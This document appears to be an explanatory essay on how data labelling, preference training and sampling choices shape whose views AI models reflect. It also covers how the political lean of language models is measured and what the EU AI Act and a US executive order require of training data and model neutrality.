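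Raters usually choose between at most four replies from one model. On average, such a set of four contained at least one reply with traditional values only 15% of the time. Drawing replies from all 21 models did not solve the problem, because the models resembled one another. Asking a single model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, and models trained on such sets learned minority preferences much better. Choosing which data to add worked better than adding more of the same, as it had for rare languages in DeepMind's experiment.

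### How averaging removes a minority's view

Suppose a comment mocks a group that makes up 10% of the population, and 80% of the group find it insulting, compared with 20% of everyone else. The share of the whole population that finds it insulting is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. If five randomly chosen people vote on whether the comment is insulting, the chance that a majority says yes is 11%. With 101 people, the chance is less than one in a million, so adding raters makes the vote more likely to go against the view of most of the group.

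Recording the average instead of the majority's verdict keeps slightly more information, but a comment that 26% of every group finds insulting would also average 26%. Weighting the two groups equally would raise the original comment's figure to 50%, and asking only the people it mocks would raise it to 80%. The label depends on the weights, and collecting more ratings cannot determine what the weights should be.

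Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer, such as whether a picture shows a dog, and raters make independent mistakes. Datasets on subjective questions often use it too. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of hate-speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority. More than half of the datasets it reviewed reported nothing about who the annotators were, so nobody can check whose views the vote overruled. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that in a dataset about emotions, the majority's labels for "disgust" agreed poorly with those of 27 of the 82 annotators. Some of the 27 may have been careless, but carelessness is unlikely to explain why a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority so often.

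*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that people with direct experience of the abuse in question are also scarce on the websites where developers hire annotators. One remedy is to keep every rating and predict each group's opinion separately. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) does this for the group that a statement targets. This makes disagreements between groups visible, but someone must still decide what to do about them.

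Preference training has a similar effect. If 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, training pushes the model towards A for everyone. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that different reward models tended to favour the same groups' opinions, so switching reward models may not help the other groups.

### Four meanings of "representative"

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) warns that "representative" has several meanings, with different practical and moral implications. Four of them matter here:

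- **A miniature of the population:** each group appears in its true proportion.
- **Equal numbers:** each group supplies the same number of examples.
- **Coverage:** the data include every kind of case the system will meet.
- **A fair say:** the people affected help decide what the data contain and what they are for.

Suppose a city wants speech recognition for its emergency line, and 94% of residents have the local accent, 5% have a second accent and 1% have a third. A proportional sample of 1,000 recordings matches this mix but contains only ten recordings of the third accent, too few to learn from. Collecting 333 recordings of each accent fixes that, but the unweighted average error on this sample would no longer match the average error for the city's callers. If volunteers made every recording in a quiet room, both samples would also fail to cover real callers, who may be shouting or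 crying. Neither sample gives residents a say in whether software should handle emergency calls.

A project can combine some of these aims. Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers from each of 22 groups, which gave them enough data on the small groups, and then weighted the results to match the census. But they found their participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. If Prolific's members differ from other people of the same age, ethnicity and politics, the correlation in Meng's identity remains.

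A fair say is the hardest of the four goals to achieve by sampling. Kirk and colleagues call participation in their own project "thin" because people who rate models rarely share in the profits. They add that asking people for their views is worth little if those views are then ignored.

### Should data mirror the world?

Some people think a model should mirror the world. Someone who asks what share of nurses are women needs the true figure, and a developer who changes such facts imposes its own views on users without telling them. Gemini's pictures of German soldiers in 1943 show the risk of such changes. However, the available data often misrepresent the world. Online images make women look younger than they are, and spending data make Black patients look healthier than they are. Some requests, such as one for a picture of a doctor, also have no single true answer.

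Others hold that even accurate records of an unjust past are a bad guide to the future. A hiring model trained on the records of a firm that rarely promoted women will rarely recommend women. Correcting for this requires someone to estimate what the world would have looked like without the injustice, which no dataset records. A wrong estimate can hurt the people it is meant to help. For example, a health model that assumes equal need can direct too little care to a group that poverty has made sicker.

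Another position is that the goal depends on the use. Santurkar and colleagues take this view of their own test, noting that an exact match with American opinion may not be desirable. A researcher who uses a model to predict an election needs the public's real opinions, including prejudiced ones, but a bank's customer-service assistant has no reason to repeat those prejudices. This is the most defensible of the three positions because it requires considering how a particular error would affect a particular person. It is hardest to apply to a general chatbot, which one person may use for many purposes.

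The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the audit of the hospital algorithm, argued in the New York Times in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He had earlier helped run an experiment that sent employers thousands of invented résumés and found that white-sounding names got more replies than Black-sounding ones. The experiment took elaborate covert work and offered no way to change the employers' minds. With the hospital algorithm, his team measured the bias from existing records, and a new label removed most of it.

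The reply is that a repair requires a target everyone accepts. The hospital algorithm had one, since few people would deny that extra care should go to sicker patients. Amsterdam had to choose among several definitions of a fair share of wrong flags, and no new label can settle what a chatbot should say about abortion. Detecting bias also requires access to a system's records, which most outsiders lack. Mullainathan's argument still has some force in these cases, because people have something definite to dispute when the target is written down. Officials in Amsterdam could argue about the model's error rates, while the caseworkers' bias stayed hidden until the city measured it.

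### Measuring political lean

A language model's apparent political lean depends heavily on how it is measured. In the Pew comparison, text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of liberals overall, but to those of conservatives on religion. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) tested small or older versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT on practical tasks. The first task was to summarise centrist reports of 1,018 political events. Gemini's summaries were closer to right-leaning coverage than the other models' were, but the differences were tiny.

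The models then sorted news articles into left, centre and right. Gemini was the best at recognising right-leaning articles and the worst at recognising left-leaning ones, which the researchers take as a sign that it is closer to the right. That inference is weak, because a model can recognise a political style without favouring it. In a third task, the models voted on old United Nations resolutions on behalf of an unnamed country. Gemini agreed with the United States less than with 180 other delegations. Together, these results don't place Gemini at a single position between left and right.

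Anthropic and OpenAI each published their own test for political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of matching requests, such as one to defend a Democratic policy and one to defend a Republican policy, and checks whether it helps equally with both. OpenAI's test uses questions that range from neutral to strongly partisan, and checks for signs of bias such as the model presenting a political opinion as its own. Both tests are closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice poll is. But each company chose its own topics and its own definition of fair treatment, and both used AI models as graders, which may share the biases they are meant to find.

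Poll-based tests have other problems. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that models' answers are sensitive to wording and that earlier studies ignored how one person's answers relate to each other. Suppose half of a country supports both gun control and legal abortion, and the other half supports neither. A model that supports each policy half the time, independently, would match the poll results for each question, but it would support both policies only a quarter of the time.

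Wightman and colleagues add that models have probably memorised questions and published results from the World Values Survey, which is one reason they used a different survey. They also had to drop eight questions that at least one model always refused to answer. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions, and a political lean could matter most on the controversial ones.

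Every test also needs a definition of neutral. The midpoint between the two main American parties would not be the midpoint in Sweden or India. On a factual question, the accurate answer may be closer to one party's position, so a model that always stays in the middle will sometimes be wrong.

### What the law asks

The EU AI Act's *Article 10* sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also examine their design choices, where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the data are supposed to measure. They must check for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. The duties therefore cover proxy labels and feedback loops as well as missing groups.

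Article 10 doesn't specify how representative the data must be. It ties the standard to the system's intended purpose and to the people and places the system will serve, which is close to the view that the goal of representation depends on the system's use. The article mostly doesn't cover a general chatbot's political opinions.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to the National Law Review, the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for systems built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028.

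The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, to find and correct bias, and only in exceptional cases with strict safeguards. The amendment also extends this permission to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems and models. Sensitive data helps because a team can't compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows, or can estimate, who belongs to each.

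The White House addressed political lean in AI with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a July 2025 executive order that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had said that DEI was the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

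The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies must carry out the order and states the neutrality principle without the DEI example. New contracts must include terms on both principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire in December 2027 unless the Office extends them.

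The guidance sets no test or passing score. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations, and an agency may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired political prompts. Under the order, developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A partisan lean that a model learned from web text or from its raters would not clearly break that rule, but it could breach the broader requirement that models be neutral.
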